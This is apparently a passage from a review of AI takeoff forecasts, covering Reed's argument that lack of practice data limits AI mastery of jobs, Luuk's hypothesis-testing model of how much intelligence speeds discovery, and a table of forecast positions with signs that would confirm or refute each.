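In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) thinks the bottleneck will be practice. AI can learn programming from the internet because programmers post their actual work there. For most jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He notes that Claude can write convincingly about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

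Reed argues that more efficient learning can't help if the relevant data don't exist. Nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product until someone tries to sell it, so automated researchers confined to a data centre couldn't simulate the answer. They would also have trouble judging their own progress. For example, software maintainers would reject almost half of the programming solutions that pass one widely used automatic test. Reed therefore expects AI to become superhuman in most fields only as businesses use it in those fields, which would be slow and expensive.

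Reed is probably right that AI can't master most jobs without doing them, but mastering them may not take very long if automated researchers first work out how to make AI learn on the job as well as a new employee does. Reed doubts that they could find a way to do this without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But unfamiliar games and old records of decisions might be enough, in which case his argument would imply a delay of perhaps a few years between automating AI research and superintelligence in most fields.

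Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to calculate how much time intelligence can save. In his model, discovery means choosing hypotheses and testing them. An agent of intelligence q picks the best available hypothesis with probability q, and otherwise picks one at random. If a share h of the hypotheses are good, its chance of picking a good one is

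q + (1 − q) × h

Every test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is, so intelligence saves time only by avoiding tests of bad hypotheses. Luuk compares an ordinary agent, with q at 0.1, and a superintelligent one, with q at 0.9. If half of the hypotheses are good, their chances of testing a good one are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times faster. If almost none are good, it is nearly nine times faster. The speedup cannot exceed the ratio of the two values of q, which here is nine.

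Luuk then simulated longer searches in which some discoveries depended on earlier ones. In the easiest search, where the agents already had most of the knowledge they needed, superintelligence made the search 1.8 times faster. In the hardest, where most hypotheses were useless and each test was slow, the search was 8.9 times faster. But even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in that case, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting where tests took a hundredth as long. Luuk calls this a dilemma for people who expect a sudden takeoff, because intelligence saves the most time when there is a lot of searching to do, but each test in the physical world is slow.

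The low ceiling comes from the numbers Luuk chose. He set q at 0.009 for the weaker agent, which limits the gain to 100-fold, and the largest gain in his simulations was about 55-fold. Nobody knows where human scientists belong on this scale. His agents also can't invent a faster test, find one experiment that settles many questions, or work out an answer from existing data, which are some of the main things good scientists do. Luuk says the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems.

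He also exempts purely digital work, including much of AI research, where tests can be very fast. In other fields, his forecast is closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse's than it first appears. If all of science resembled his hardest case, in which research goes 8.9 times faster, a decade would bring 89 years of progress.

### Telling the forecasts apart

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider slower forecasts if AI automates more than half of AI research, or independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Even a much higher share wouldn't show whether progress will keep accelerating, because the remaining tasks might limit the overall pace. A faster rise in efficiency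 while computing power stayed the same would be better evidence.

The forecasts also differ on what would happen if developers ran more copies of an old model instead of a new one, or gave AI a job it was never trained to do.

| Position | Expected pace | First sign to look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many human-level AIs are enough | A large jump, which fades unless the number of copies keeps growing | Research output rises when a laboratory runs more copies of the same model | Ten times as many copies produce hardly any more useful results |
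| Accumulated knowledge is the limit | Gradual gains over decades, faster where testing is cheap | AI improves most in the jobs where businesses already use it | AI masters unfamiliar jobs in days without any workplace data |
| Greater intelligence is decisive | Sudden advances when a better model arrives | A new model solves problems that its predecessor could not solve with far more computing power | Large teams of older models keep matching the newest one |
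| Breadth and learning matter most | Slow until AI learns on the job, then fast in many occupations at once | An AI employee gets steadily better at an ordinary office job over several months | Models that learn nothing after training replace most office workers |
| AI research will run away | Years of AI progress in months | Efficiency improves faster and faster on a fixed amount of computing power | AI does nearly all AI research and efficiency gains still slow down |
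| AI will level off near human ability | Falling prices but little further gain in quality | New models stop improving at work that only people can judge | AI clearly surpasses the best experts at that work |
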